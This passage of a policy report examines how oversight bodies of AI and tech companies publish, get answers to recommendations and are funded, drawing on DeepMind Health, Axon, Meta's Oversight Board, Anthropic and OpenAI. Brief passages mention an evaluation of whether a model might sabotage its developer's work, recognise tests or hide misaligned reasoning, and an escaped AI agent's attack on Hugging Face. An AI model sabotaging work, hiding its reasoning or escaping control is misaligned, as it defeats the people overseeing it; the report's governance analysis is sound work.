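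| To explain a resignation | One of the two thought it pointless to stay | A confidentiality agreement that continues after she leaves |

A committee might have only some of these rights. For example, it could publish a report every year but have no way to tell readers that two of its five members disagreed with the report.

### What keeps overseers quiet

A confidentiality agreement is a contract, so the company can sue a member who breaks it. Directors may not need to sign one, because their duty of loyalty generally requires them to keep board information private. A director who loses a vote can ask to have her dissent recorded in the minutes, which the public doesn't normally see.

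The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, which has a duty to its mission. They could argue that a public warning served that mission, but a court might reply that a private warning to the attorney general would have served it with less damage. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) are not Anthropic directors, but they receive information under an unpublished agreement that may restrict what they can say.

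Securities law can restrict disclosure or require it. A listed company's directors generally can't tell favoured investors about a delayed model before telling the public. But if a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive knows of the disagreement, the company must disclose it within four business days. The company must also file any letter from the director about the resignation.

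Now that Anthropic is listed, that rule covers the directors the LTBT elects, but not its trustees. If OpenAI Group lists its shares, the rule probably won't cover Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano, because they sit only on the Foundation's board. They are the two SSC members most independent of OpenAI Group, and they could then leave in protest without the company having to tell investors why.

Security is a good reason for some secrecy, whatever the contracts require. A report that explained how testers got past a model's safeguards against biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon.

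### DeepMind Health's free-speaking panel

DeepMind, the AI company that Google bought in 2014, started a health unit in February 2016. Its main product was Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to possible kidney injury. In late 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had sent DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients for testing the app.

DeepMind announced its health unit and a panel of nine unpaid reviewers at the same time. In its first report, the panel described unusually generous terms (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017). Its members signed no confidentiality agreement and could speak freely to the press. They set their own agenda and hired experts at DeepMind's expense without needing approval. DeepMind required only that they publish an annual report. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who chose the reviewers, admitted that the company's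 lawyers had needed some persuading.

The panel saw unredacted copies of DeepMind's hospital contracts and commissioned a legal opinion on the Royal Free data. It also sent security consultants into the data centre. They found 11 vulnerabilities, ten minor and one of medium severity. Another consultancy noticed that clinicians couldn't use the app while wearing surgical gloves. The panel published reports from its consultants as appendices, so readers didn't have to rely on its summaries.

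In its first report, the panel criticised the original data-sharing agreement as unclear and said DeepMind had done too little to address fears that Google would get patients' data. But the panel's lawyers found that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf, which made the hospital responsible for complying with data protection law. The UK's privacy regulator ruled that same week that the Royal Free had broken that law. The panel had no authority to review the hospital's conduct, so although it was free to publish, it could report on only part of what had happened.

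Good access didn't guarantee that the reviewers understood everything, either. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported that they seemed unsure how the company applied AI to medical records. Their uncertainty was embarrassing for the panel, but it became public because journalists could question its members at a briefing. Outsiders can't easily discover the same confusion in a committee that doesn't speak publicly.

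The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel's second report (2018) was more critical of DeepMind's relationship with its parent company, Alphabet, which also owns Google. The panel asked how the health unit would make money and whether Alphabet could overrule the unit's promises. DeepMind's website said patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", but its breast-screening project used Google's cloud. The panel thought the cloud was secure but asked DeepMind to explain what the promise meant. It also recommended finding ways to make such commitments survive changes of leadership or decisions by the owners.

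King (2018) replied politely in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, writing that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better". Five months later, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the team behind Streams would join Google. Research Professional News reported that the move also ended the panel.

Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reports DeepMind's explanation that the panel focused too much on the UK to suit an international business. British experts on the National Health Service might have struggled to oversee hospitals in other countries, but DeepMind could have added foreign members. It had approved three new reviewers only months before.

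The panel had strong rights to publish but no protection against being disbanded. Its reports didn't keep the health unit separate from Google, but they left a public record that the reviewers had warned about Alphabet's control in June, before DeepMind announced the transfer to Google in November.

### Axon's ethics board and the armed drones

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, created an AI ethics board in 2018 to advise it. According to Police Magazine, Axon promised one or two public reports a year on the board's work. The first, in June 2019, concluded that face recognition was too unreliable for body cameras, and Axon agreed not to develop it for that use. Policing Project's *Axon AI ethics Board* lists two more reports, one from October 2019 that called for regulation of automated licence plate readers and one that reviewed 2020.

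Unlike DeepMind's reviewers, Axon's advisers signed limited confidentiality agreements. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) explains that members could discuss a product once Axon had made it public, but not products in development or any that Axon never brought to market. The members thought the agreements made Axon's staff more open with them. They also reported that Axon had agreed every time they wanted to tell journalists something the agreements arguably covered.

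Under these terms, the board needed permission to disclose that it had privately talked Axon out of a dangerous product, but its members could freely criticise a product that Axon launched against the board's advice. The public would therefore tend to hear more about the board's failures than its successes.

In 2021 Axon told the board about a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how the board spent more than a year on the idea. The board narrowed the question to a small pilot in which officers would fly the drone only where approaching someone would endanger them. It also designed safeguards, including a lock to prevent the weapon from firing until a supervisor confirmed that its use was lawful.

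In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against even this pilot. Supporters thought the safeguards were good enough and the drones could prevent some of the roughly 1,000 fatal police shootings in the United States each year. Opponents doubted that about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality would follow the rules if the pilot led to wider sales.

Less than three weeks later, on 2 June, Axon announced a much bigger plan. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, it proposed placing Taser drones and surveillance cameras in schools and other public places.

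Axon had consulted the board members at length about police drones. The members had briefly discussed responding to school shootings as a possible use, but Axon had never asked them to evaluate it. Axon told them about the announcement shortly beforehand, and they pleaded with the company to hold back.

Axon promised in its published principles to have a discussion with the board when the company was *considering* a technology with substantial ethical risks. Saying that it had only announced a plan and hadn't launched a product therefore wouldn't be a very good defence.

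Nine members resigned on 6 June, and all nine signed the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). The board probably had 12 members, as the former members' later report states, since that number matches the eight-to-four vote. The press release, Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), gives the number as 13.

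If that is right, at least one of the nine had voted *for* the police pilot, so the resignations were about more than opposition to armed drones. The nine wrote that they had seen Axon reject their advice before and had accepted that they were "advisory only". This time, they objected that the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them and embraced the kind of constant surveillance they had warned against for years.

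Axon paused the project as the members resigned, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reports that Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, called it "unfortunate" that they had resigned before the company could address their technical questions. But The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) describes the halt as temporary. By January 2023, Smith was trying to persuade teachers and the public to accept armed drones.

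That month the nine former members published the report on their deliberations, including the arguments of the four who had supported the pilot. Their confidentiality agreements still applied, so they used only product information that Axon had already released. Axon's announcement had made much of the report possible. If the company had quietly started developing the school drones, the nine might have had to resign without saying why.

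### Helen Toner's academic paper

An overseer can get into trouble for public criticism that reveals no secrets. In October 2023 Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, an academic paper on how governments and companies can show that they mean what they promise. It praised Anthropic for holding back its Claude model and suggested that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had spurred other companies to cut corners.

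That November, The New York Times reported that Sam Altman had reprimanded Toner. He told colleagues by email that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended it as academic work. OpenAI's leaders then discussed whether to remove her. According to former directors, Altman misled one of them at that time about Tasha McCauley's view.

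Altman's objection was reasonable, because regulators and journalists may assume that a director who criticises her company has inside knowledge, even if she is only discussing public events. Toner could also have warned him before publication. But the comparison with Anthropic was relevant to the paper's subject, and a director who is never allowed to say that a competitor was more careful has very little freedom to speak.

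Toner lost her seat in the deal that brought Altman back, after she had voted to dismiss him, and not because of the paper alone. Still, the dispute shows that a chief executive can make public criticism risky for a director without using a confidentiality agreement. Other directors who wanted to keep their seats might reasonably have decided not to publish.

### What the SSC and the LTBT tell the public

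Neither the SSC nor the LTBT appears to publish regular reports in its own name, and it is unclear whether either could do so without its company's consent. OpenAI announced the SSC's recommendations in 2024, and OpenAI Group, not the SSC, must write the annual report on progress toward the company's mission. Anthropic announced the LTBT's choice of Vas Narasimhan as a director. Meta's Oversight Board, by contrast, publishes its decisions itself.

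It took a lawsuit by one of OpenAI's competitors, *Musk v. Altman*, for Kolter to reveal that the SSC had formally requested two delays. Publishing the number does not seem to have harmed OpenAI, so the company could presumably have released it earlier.

Individual members sometimes say more. When Christiano joined the SSC, he warned frankly about loss of control, but this was his personal opinion, not a committee finding. California's attorney general has used the warning in his lawsuit against OpenAI, so the company's lawyers might prefer its next overseer to be less frank.

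### How much should overseers publish?

The main argument against letting overseers publish is that managers will be more honest with people who can't embarrass them. The members of Axon's board agreed, at least in 2019. Suleyman also wanted his panel to be a safe place for DeepMind to share its mistakes, but he let the reviewers publish whatever they liked, and they said the company was very open with them. Confidentiality may help, but DeepMind's experience suggests that candour doesn't always require it.

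A frontier AI company does have more to keep confidential than DeepMind Health did. DeepMind Health's panel mostly examined hospital contracts and an app, while the SSC may discuss an unreleased model's design or an unpatched security flaw. Publishing such details could help competitors and criminals. A company might also be reluctant to create a strong committee if the committee's honest reports would drive away customers while rivals with no committee looked safe.

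On the other hand, publicity may be an advisory panel's only real source of influence. The SSC needs it less, because it can halt a release. But outsiders can't judge whether the committee uses that power well if they never hear what it decided. Public reports would help staff too. An employee who saw that the committee had taken an earlier warning seriously might feel less need to write a public letter.

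Several compromises would protect dangerous details without leaving the public entirely in the dark:

- **Notice:** In 2018 DeepMind Health's reviewers agreed to give the company at least five working days' notice of anything they published outside the annual report. DeepMind could prepare a reply or point out a mistake, but it couldn't block publication.
- **Redaction:** The company could remove specified secrets while the committee remained free to say that it disagreed with a cut. Anthropic already accepts a similar arrangement with the evaluator METR.
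- **Delay:** The committee could report a security flaw once staff had fixed it, or after 90 days if they hadn't, unless publication would still be dangerous. Security researchers often give software companies a similar deadline.
- **A bare record:** The committee could publish how many releases it had reviewed, how many it had delayed, and whether any member had dissented, with no technical information at all.

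The SSC could most easily start by publishing the bare record, since Kolter has already disclosed part of it in court. Publishing it would also give dissenting members some protection. If the record showed a three-to-two vote, journalists and regulators would know to ask about the disagreement, even if the two dissenters couldn't yet explain it.

Resignations need their own rule, because a member who leaves in protest loses access to the company and has only one chance to be heard. The company could promise that any member who resigns may publish a short explanation after five working days' notice. During that time, an outside lawyer could remove dangerous or commercially secret details, but could not remove anything just because it made the company look bad.

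## Must the company answer its overseers' recommendations?

An oversight body that can't force an AI company to follow its recommendations may still be able to make the company explain publicly why it refuses. For example, if managers rejected a safety committee's recommendation to run monitoring software on every internal test because it would cost too much, the company would have to say so publicly. Meta has to respond publicly and give its reasons when its Oversight Board recommends a policy change. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have made a comparable promise to its overseers or outside evaluators.

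A useful duty to respond has four parts. The company needs a deadline, or it can go on considering the recommendation until the tests are over. It should reply in public, so that people outside the committee can judge the answer. If it refuses, it should give reasons specific enough to dispute, such as "monitoring would slow our tests by a third", rather than a general assurance like "we take monitoring seriously". Finally, somebody has to check later whether the company did what it agreed to do, because otherwise its easiest response is to accept every recommendation and change very little.

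### Comply or explain in Britain

Comply or explain is a duty to follow a recommendation or say publicly why not. It comes from British corporate governance, where in 1992 a committee under the businessman Adrian Cadbury produced a code of good practice for listed companies. Companies could depart from the code if they said so and gave reasons. William Kay, a Financial Times journalist, named the system "comply-or-explain", and more than 50 countries have imitated the code, according to Board Agenda.

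The comply-or-explain system allows sensible exceptions. The code discourages companies from letting one person serve as both chair and chief executive. A law that banned this outright would also prohibit a chair from stepping in for six months after the chief executive died. Under comply or explain, the company can describe the situation and say when it will end.

Many explanations have been much less informative. In *Corporate governance in the UK*, Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) studied 245 non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004. They found that compliance rose, but companies that didn't comply often gave standard explanations. A sentence such as "the board considers its present arrangements appropriate" would fit almost any company and any departure from the code.

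The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which maintains the code, later found that an unexpectedly high number of companies in its sample claimed full compliance but couldn't demonstrate it in their reports, according to HSF Kramer's *FRC report on improving comply or explain reporting* (2021). These companies avoided having to explain departures from the code by not admitting to them. In *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026), more than three decades after the first code, the FRC was still advising companies on how to write "clear and meaningful explanations".

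British companies did change their conduct, however. The FRC's *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012) credits the code with making fully independent audit committees normal in the UK well before European law required even one independent member. The FRC isn't a neutral judge of its own code, but its claim fits the rise in compliance that Arcot and colleagues found. Perhaps most companies complied because explaining was awkward, while those determined not to comply wrote whatever explanation would be accepted that year.

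### What Meta has to do and what it only has to answer

Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), Meta must reply publicly within 60 days to the board's non-binding recommendations about its general policies. It must carry out the board's binding rulings on posts within seven days, unless doing so could break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context and treat them the same way if it decides this is technically feasible.

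If the board rules that Meta wrongly removed a protester's post, Meta has to restore it. If the board also recommends a more tolerant rule on protest slogans, Meta can decline and keep removing slogans that the ruling doesn't cover.

A user who appeals to the board might wait about eight months to learn whether Meta will change its policy. The board may take 90 days to select the appeal and aims to decide it within another 90, and Meta then has 60 days to respond to any recommendation. The board can decide urgent cases within 30 days, but Meta still has 60 days to respond. An AI company could release several models in eight months, so a safety committee would need much shorter deadlines.

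The deadline for Meta's reply has also become longer. Facebook originally proposed 30 days, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook proposes bylaws for Oversight Board's operations & procedures*, and Meta still promises a reply within 30 days in its *Further asked questions*. Under the current bylaws, Meta can amend the section that contains the deadline after consulting the board, if the trustees who manage the board's funding agree. It needs the consent of two-thirds of the board's members only if the change would remove an authority the board already has, which a longer deadline arguably wouldn't do.

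The board can't review everything on Meta's services. The bylaws exclude:

- private messages, and everything on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram Direct
- posts in Marketplace, fundraisers and Facebook Dating, as well as spam
- decisions about intellectual property
- posts that Meta has blocked because they are illegal, and some others that could expose Meta to legal action

Meta decides whether a case is ineligible on legal grounds, but it must tell the board which rule applies and why. It may also refuse the board's requests for extra information, for example because it considers the information unnecessary or because its lawyers' advice is confidential. The board's remit is still growing in some areas. Turner (2026) writes in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the board will for the first time review Meta's approach to disabling accounts.

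### How many recommendations has Meta followed?

Meta's Oversight Board reported in December 2025 that it had made more than 300 recommendations and that Meta had implemented 75% of them (*Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026*, 2025). The remaining quarter could include recommendations that Meta was still working on and ones it had refused. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of that month, according to Turner.

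Meta gives more detail in the appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, which sorts 89 recommendations by their current status.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 21 | 24% |
| In progress | 49 | 55% |
| Long term | 17 | 19% |
| No further updates | 2 | 2% |

Meta had finished 24% of the recommendations on this list and had finished or was working on 79%, so Meta and a critic could cite different figures. Neither figure describes Meta's record since 2020, because the list covers only 89 of the 326 recommendations and presumably leaves out most of those Meta completed earlier. The list also doesn't give a reliable count of refusals, since "no further updates" might mean that Meta has refused or that it considers its work done.

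Even with complete records, the compliance rate depends on what counts as compliance. Suppose a board makes 100 recommendations. The company accepts 80, refuses 20, and later reports implementing 60. The board checks those 60. It confirms 40, finds that the company hasn't really carried out 5, and can't get enough evidence to judge the other 15.

| Definition of compliance | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
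| Accepted | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Implemented according to the company, as a share of those it accepted | 60 of 80 | 75% |
| Implemented according to the company, as a share of all recommendations | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Verified by the board | 40 of 100 | 40% |

All four rates are accurate. The verified rate is the most cautious, but it could be unfair to the company because some of the 15 unverified changes may be real. The true rate lies between 40% and 55%. A board should therefore publish the number of changes it couldn't verify, especially if the company withheld the evidence.

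None of these rates reflects how important each recommendation was. An AI company could accept nine recommendations about record-keeping, refuse a recommendation to delay a dangerous model, and report 90% acceptance.

Results can be more informative than acceptance rates. After the board asked Meta to notify users more clearly when it removed their posts at a government's request, Meta measured how often it sent these notices. Turner reports that the rate rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over a year. These are Meta's own figures, but they measure something users would notice. Other results are harder to interpret. After a 2022 decision on a slogan against Iran's supreme leader, Instagram posts containing it increased by 29%. The decision probably contributed, but events in Iran could also have affected how many people used the slogan.

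### What does Anthropic owe its reviewers?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, doesn't require the company to answer the outside experts who review its risk reports. Anthropic asks these reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a report. They should assess the evidence and reasoning, identify any disagreements, and recommend ways to reduce the risks.

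The outside reviews may also come too late to influence the decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report first. Anthropic then sends it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), and sends it to the reviewers within a week of that. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the LTBT consider a report, and that it may later require this.

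Anthropic has to complete an outside review only in certain cases, such as when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the report's redactions would prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The LTBT can also demand a review, a right it gained in April 2026 along with the right to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). A review for the trust can be private, so the public might never learn what the reviewers recommended.

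Both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if Anthropic decides to go ahead despite a serious risk and a major reason is that competitors' models already create similar dangers. This power goes well beyond a right to be heard. It is the closest thing to a veto over models among the trust's published powers, although it is unclear whether withholding approval would stop a model that Anthropic already uses internally.

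Anthropic must explain some departures from its own plans. If it describes a safeguard in a risk report, it must keep to that description or report any noteworthy change, usually in the next report. It must also discuss any missed goals from its published safety roadmap. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the greater transparency but points out that the roadmap and risk reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

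In practice, Anthropic has engaged with its reviewers more than its policy requires. METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. It recommended investigating more deeply whether the model recognises tests and hides misaligned reasoning. In May, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of another risk report in ways METR had already reviewed. This engagement is a good sign, but a company that revises its report hasn't necessarily changed its safeguards, and Anthropic could stop cooperating without breaking its policy.

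### What does OpenAI owe its advisers and evaluators?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend that the company release a model, test it further or add stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Senior leaders can reject that advice, but the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees their decisions, so it could ask why they refused, for example, another month of tests. However, OpenAI hasn't clearly promised to report every rejection to the committee or to disclose any to the public.

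In 2024, OpenAI promised to publish the recommendations it adopted from its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). This also fell short of "comply or explain", which would have required it to list the recommendations it rejected and say why.

OpenAI has at least once followed up on outside advice in public view. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on the safety experiments for gpt-oss, two models whose weights OpenAI had released, along with details of OpenAI's follow-up. OpenAI could follow up publicly on every outside assessment, but it doesn't appear to have promised this to the four embedded assessors it named in November 2026.

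One of the four, Apollo Research, had foreseen the problem, warning in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about frontier AI. OpenAI and Transluce, another of the four, intend to carry out a second assessment in early 2027. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by thezvi, that assessment would include information on how test results affect release decisions. It could reveal whether OpenAI acts on bad results, although Transluce would be studying OpenAI's own tests, not its response to outsiders' recommendations.

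A public reply also requires a public recommendation. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that some existing contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If a recommendation reveals a secret, the company could send its full answer to the board's safety committee and publish a shorter one.

### Is a polite refusal worth having?

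Critics can reasonably object that a duty to respond produces well-written replies rather than safer models, and the British evidence partly supports them. An AI company's lawyers and communications staff could write a polite reply to every recommendation, and the more time a committee spends reading these replies, the less it has to examine the models.

A duty to respond publicly could make the advice worse. Managers who want to avoid refusing a recommendation in public may ask the committee to raise its concerns by telephone. The committee may also soften its recommendations to keep the acceptance rate high or to avoid embarrassing people it has to work with.

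On the other hand, a recorded refusal shows what the company knew and when. Suppose the SSC had publicly recommended in May 2026 that OpenAI monitor all its cyber evaluations, and OpenAI had replied that this was unnecessary. After the attack on Hugging Face, California's attorney general could have quoted the reply in his lawsuit. There is no evidence that the committee made such a recommendation, but a duty to publish recommendations and replies would let outsiders find out whether it had.

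The reasons a company gives can also expose it to legal risk. California's SB 53 prohibits AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that refused extra monitoring because "our current system covers all tests" would risk violating this law if it knew the system was often off. Investors in a listed company such as Anthropic might also sue over a false explanation that affected the share price. A vague answer carries much less legal risk, so lawyers will tend to prefer one.

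A few rules could make it harder for the company to give vague answers. They could require it to answer "accept", "accept in part" or "refuse", and to give a date for anything it accepts. If it missed the deadline, the committee could record a refusal. The committee could also publish a short note when it thinks a reply doesn't address the recommendation. The Oversight Board must already cover the timeliness of Meta's responses in its annual report.

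Even a clear refusal matters only if someone who reads it can act on it. In Britain, shareholders who dislike an explanation can vote against the directors. Anthropic's outside shareholders can't outvote its founders, and the people a dangerous model might harm may own no shares. AI companies would therefore probably feel more pressure from regulators, or from an oversight body with other powers. The SSC, for instance, could refuse to clear OpenAI's next model until the company had properly answered its recommendations on the last one.

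## Who pays for the overseers and their staff?

Part-time committee members rarely have time to read a company's replies, compare them with the test results and follow up on missing replies. They need staff to do this work, and the company they oversee usually pays for that staff.

An oversight body's dependence on company funding matters even if no member owns shares in the company or hopes to work there. A committee with no staff has to rely on papers that managers wrote. A committee with staff is better off, but managers who set its budget every year can weaken it without the publicity that abolishing it would bring.

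The easiest way for managers to weaken a safety committee through its budget is to keep the budget flat while costs rise. In a hypothetical case, the budget stays the same for three years while the cost of hiring AI specialists rises by 20% a year. The committee can then afford only 58% as much expertise as it could at the start. If the company has also doubled the number of models it releases, the committee has 29% as much for each model. Managers could still truthfully say that they had never cut the committee's budget.

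Overseers may also change their behaviour to avoid a budget cut. A committee that expects a decision on next year's budget in November might delay an awkward report until December.

### Four ways to fund an overseer

| Arrangement | Who can cut the money | How fast | Who would find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual company budget | Managers or the board | At the next budget, or at once through a hiring freeze | The overseers, and the public only if they speak up |
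| Contractual duty to provide support | The company, by breaking the contract or carrying it out slowly | Within weeks, though a court might later step in | The other party to the contract |
| Irrevocable trust | Nobody can take back money already paid in, but the company can refuse further grants | When the trust runs out, perhaps years later | The trustees, and the public if the company announced its earlier grants |
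| Fees paid through a third party | The third party, or a company that leaves the scheme | Usually when the current fee period ends | The third party and any other companies that pay |

An annual budget suits a company that doesn't yet know how much oversight it needs. It also lets the company stop funding a body that does poor work, or one that provides more effective oversight than the company wants.

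A contract gives more protection, but only if somebody can afford to enforce it. Overseers are in a weak position to sue the company for money if they need its funding to hire a lawyer.

Paying through a third party separates the company from the people who check it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, created a regulator for auditors and funded it mainly through fees on listed companies, roughly in proportion to their market value. A company that dislikes the regulator's findings can't withhold its fee. In a voluntary scheme, it could leave. If five AI companies shared the cost equally, one departure would remove a fifth of the money. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic funds its main oversight body through a third party.

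### The Oversight Board's trust

In December 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board. Trustees manage the money, which Meta expected to cover the board's staff, offices and other costs for about six years. In July 2022 Meta promised another $150 million.

The first grant, of $130 million, came to about $22 million a year, which was probably too little. According to the board, by April 2025 Meta had allocated at least $35 million a year for the previous three years and had committed to funding the board through 2027. At $35 million a year, the first grant would have lasted less than four years. The later allocations may overlap with the 2022 grant.

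The board cut staff in 2024 and said this would let it concentrate on its most effective work. Meta could not have forced the cuts by reclaiming money from the trust, but trustees who doubt that another grant is coming have a good reason to spend less now. If the trust had $70 million left, it could fund the board for two years at $35 million a year, or for three and a half years at $20 million. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether such trustees were saving sensibly or responding to pressure from the company.

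The board has remained willing to criticise Meta. In April 2025 it publicly objected to how hastily Meta had changed its content rules that January, even though the board would eventually need more of Meta's money.

Meta's funding commitment runs through 2027, so it has about a year left. Unless Meta extends it early, the board will be judging Meta's policies in 2027 while Meta decides how much, if anything, to pay for 2028. The trust has therefore protected the board better from sudden retaliation than from gradual pressure.

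Even that limited protection would help an AI safety committee. With three years of costs in a trust, it could block a profitable model and still pay its investigators the next month. A company might reasonably hesitate to commit that much money to an untested body, because it would have to keep funding the overseers even if they proved incompetent. The company could reduce this risk by starting with a smaller grant, as long as it promised to decide on the next one well before the first ran out.

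### OpenAI's duty to support its nonprofit

OpenAI Group supports the OpenAI Foundation through a contract. Clause 13 of the memorandum between OpenAI's nonprofit and the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. These can include employees, advanced research, AI models and the tools for using them. The Foundation's board has the final word on what it needs, and OpenAI Group can't end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent.

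This arrangement is generous on paper. If the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) wanted two security engineers for six months and a version of an unreleased model without its safeguards, the Foundation could insist on both.

However, the Foundation has to demand this support, and most of its directors also sit on the board of the company that must provide it. Clause 13 doesn't mention the SSC or guarantee it a budget or a minimum number of staff. Employees on loan to the committee would also know they would return to the managers whose work they had checked.

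In September 2026 the coalition Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group. The Foundation did not make its first full-time hires until March, nearly five months after the restructuring, and the coalition describes the Foundation's hires as being for grantmaking and general operations. They include Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads the Foundation's work on AI resilience, and Jacob Trefethen, who leads its work on life sciences. The Foundation had not appointed a chief executive.

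The support agreement is unpublished, so OpenAI Group could be lending staff to the SSC without outsiders knowing. Paul Christiano joined the committee that same month, but as a member rather than as staff. There is no clear public sign that the Foundation has hired oversight staff since.

The Foundation can afford six full-time investigators. Assuming each cost $1 million a year, they would take up no more than 0.6% of the $1 billion or more that the Foundation planned in March to spend over the following year. If the Foundation hired them directly, they would not depend on OpenAI Group for their jobs. They would still need OpenAI Group's cooperation to access its systems, which is where clause 13 would be most useful.

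The Foundation's wealth also depends on the value of the company it oversees. Not For Private Gain puts the Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group at close to $200 billion. If the SSC delayed a model and OpenAI Group lost 1% of its value, the Foundation would be about $2 billion poorer on paper. The SSC's members can't count this as a loss to a stockholder, but a member could describe it as $2 billion less for curing diseases.

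OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the annual training required for directors who serve on both its board and the Foundation's, which covers their duties to each organisation. A lawyer who worked only for the Foundation might be quicker to point out a conflict between the two. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own counsel.

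The coalition also wants OpenAI Group to quantify, in its annual report, the funding, staff and technology it provides to the SSC. The company could easily publish these figures without revealing secrets. Outsiders would learn more from seeing, for example, that the staff had fallen from five to two than from a general assurance that the committee has the support it needs.

### Experts for the attorney general

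Under clause 20, the California Attorney General can sometimes hire experts and have the Foundation pay the actual, reasonable and direct costs of their review. The Attorney General chooses the experts, so OpenAI can't pick a friendly reviewer. Delaware's Attorney General has a comparable right.

The California right applies only to material transactions that require the Foundation to give the state 21 days' notice. These are:

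- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to OpenAI Group's mission
- a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its other special share rights
- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California

Clause 20 would let the attorney general hire bankers and AI researchers at the Foundation's expense if OpenAI Group agreed to sell itself to a competitor. OpenAI's planned stock-market listing would trigger the clause only if it involved one of the four changes it covers. The clause doesn't cover hiring people to investigate an escaped AI agent, so his office has to find other money for any experts it needs in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, unless a court later orders OpenAI to reimburse it.

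Clause 20 also requires the charitable Foundation, rather than the business, to pay for the state's experts. That leaves less money for grants, although the amounts would probably be tiny compared with the Foundation's wealth.

### What Anthropic's trustees receive

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has no publicly known fund for its own work, unlike the Oversight Board's trust, which exists to hold money. The LTBT's Class T share carries no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so the trustees can't pay for staff out of dividends.

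The trustees' agreement with Anthropic lets them ask the company for resources as well as information. Anthropic may refuse clearly unreasonable expenses. It would struggle to refuse to pay for two analysts on those grounds, but it could more easily refuse to repeat a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars for the trustees to observe.

Having to ask for money is still a disadvantage, because a request can reveal what the trustees are worried about. If they asked Anthropic to pay for a lawyer who specialises in removing chief executives, Dario Amodei might suspect that they were considering removing him. A fixed annual sum that the trustees could spend without explanation would avoid this problem.

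The trust does have one source of professional help, a Delaware trust institution that serves as its administrative trustee, but that institution's job is not to investigate AI models. Morley and colleagues explain that it has only narrow powers, which are meant to keep the trust under Delaware law.

Less is known about the trustees' pay. Anthropic gave no figure for their pay, staff or budget when it introduced the trust in 2023, and neither did its outside lawyers. The trustees hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) confirmed when Ben Bernanke joined them in July, but they could receive a fixed fee.

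Trustees' pay could affect how well they do the job. An unpaid trustee with a demanding career elsewhere may spend only a few hours a month on Anthropic. A trustee paid $500,000 a year can spend much more time on the job, but may not want to annoy whoever sets the fee. Because the trustees elect their own successors, Anthropic can't end a critic's pay by refusing her another one-year term. But if the company sets the fee, it might be able to cut every trustee's pay.

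Outsiders might never hear about such a cut. Listed companies must report what they pay their directors, but the trustees aren't directors, and loops points out that the trust has no duty to make public filings.

The trustees would notice, and they could replace the directors who had allowed it. The SSC could refuse to clear OpenAI's next model until the committee had enough staff to review it. OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI has no comparable way to defend its budget, because the company can launch products without the council's agreement.

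## Does a veto change what the company does?

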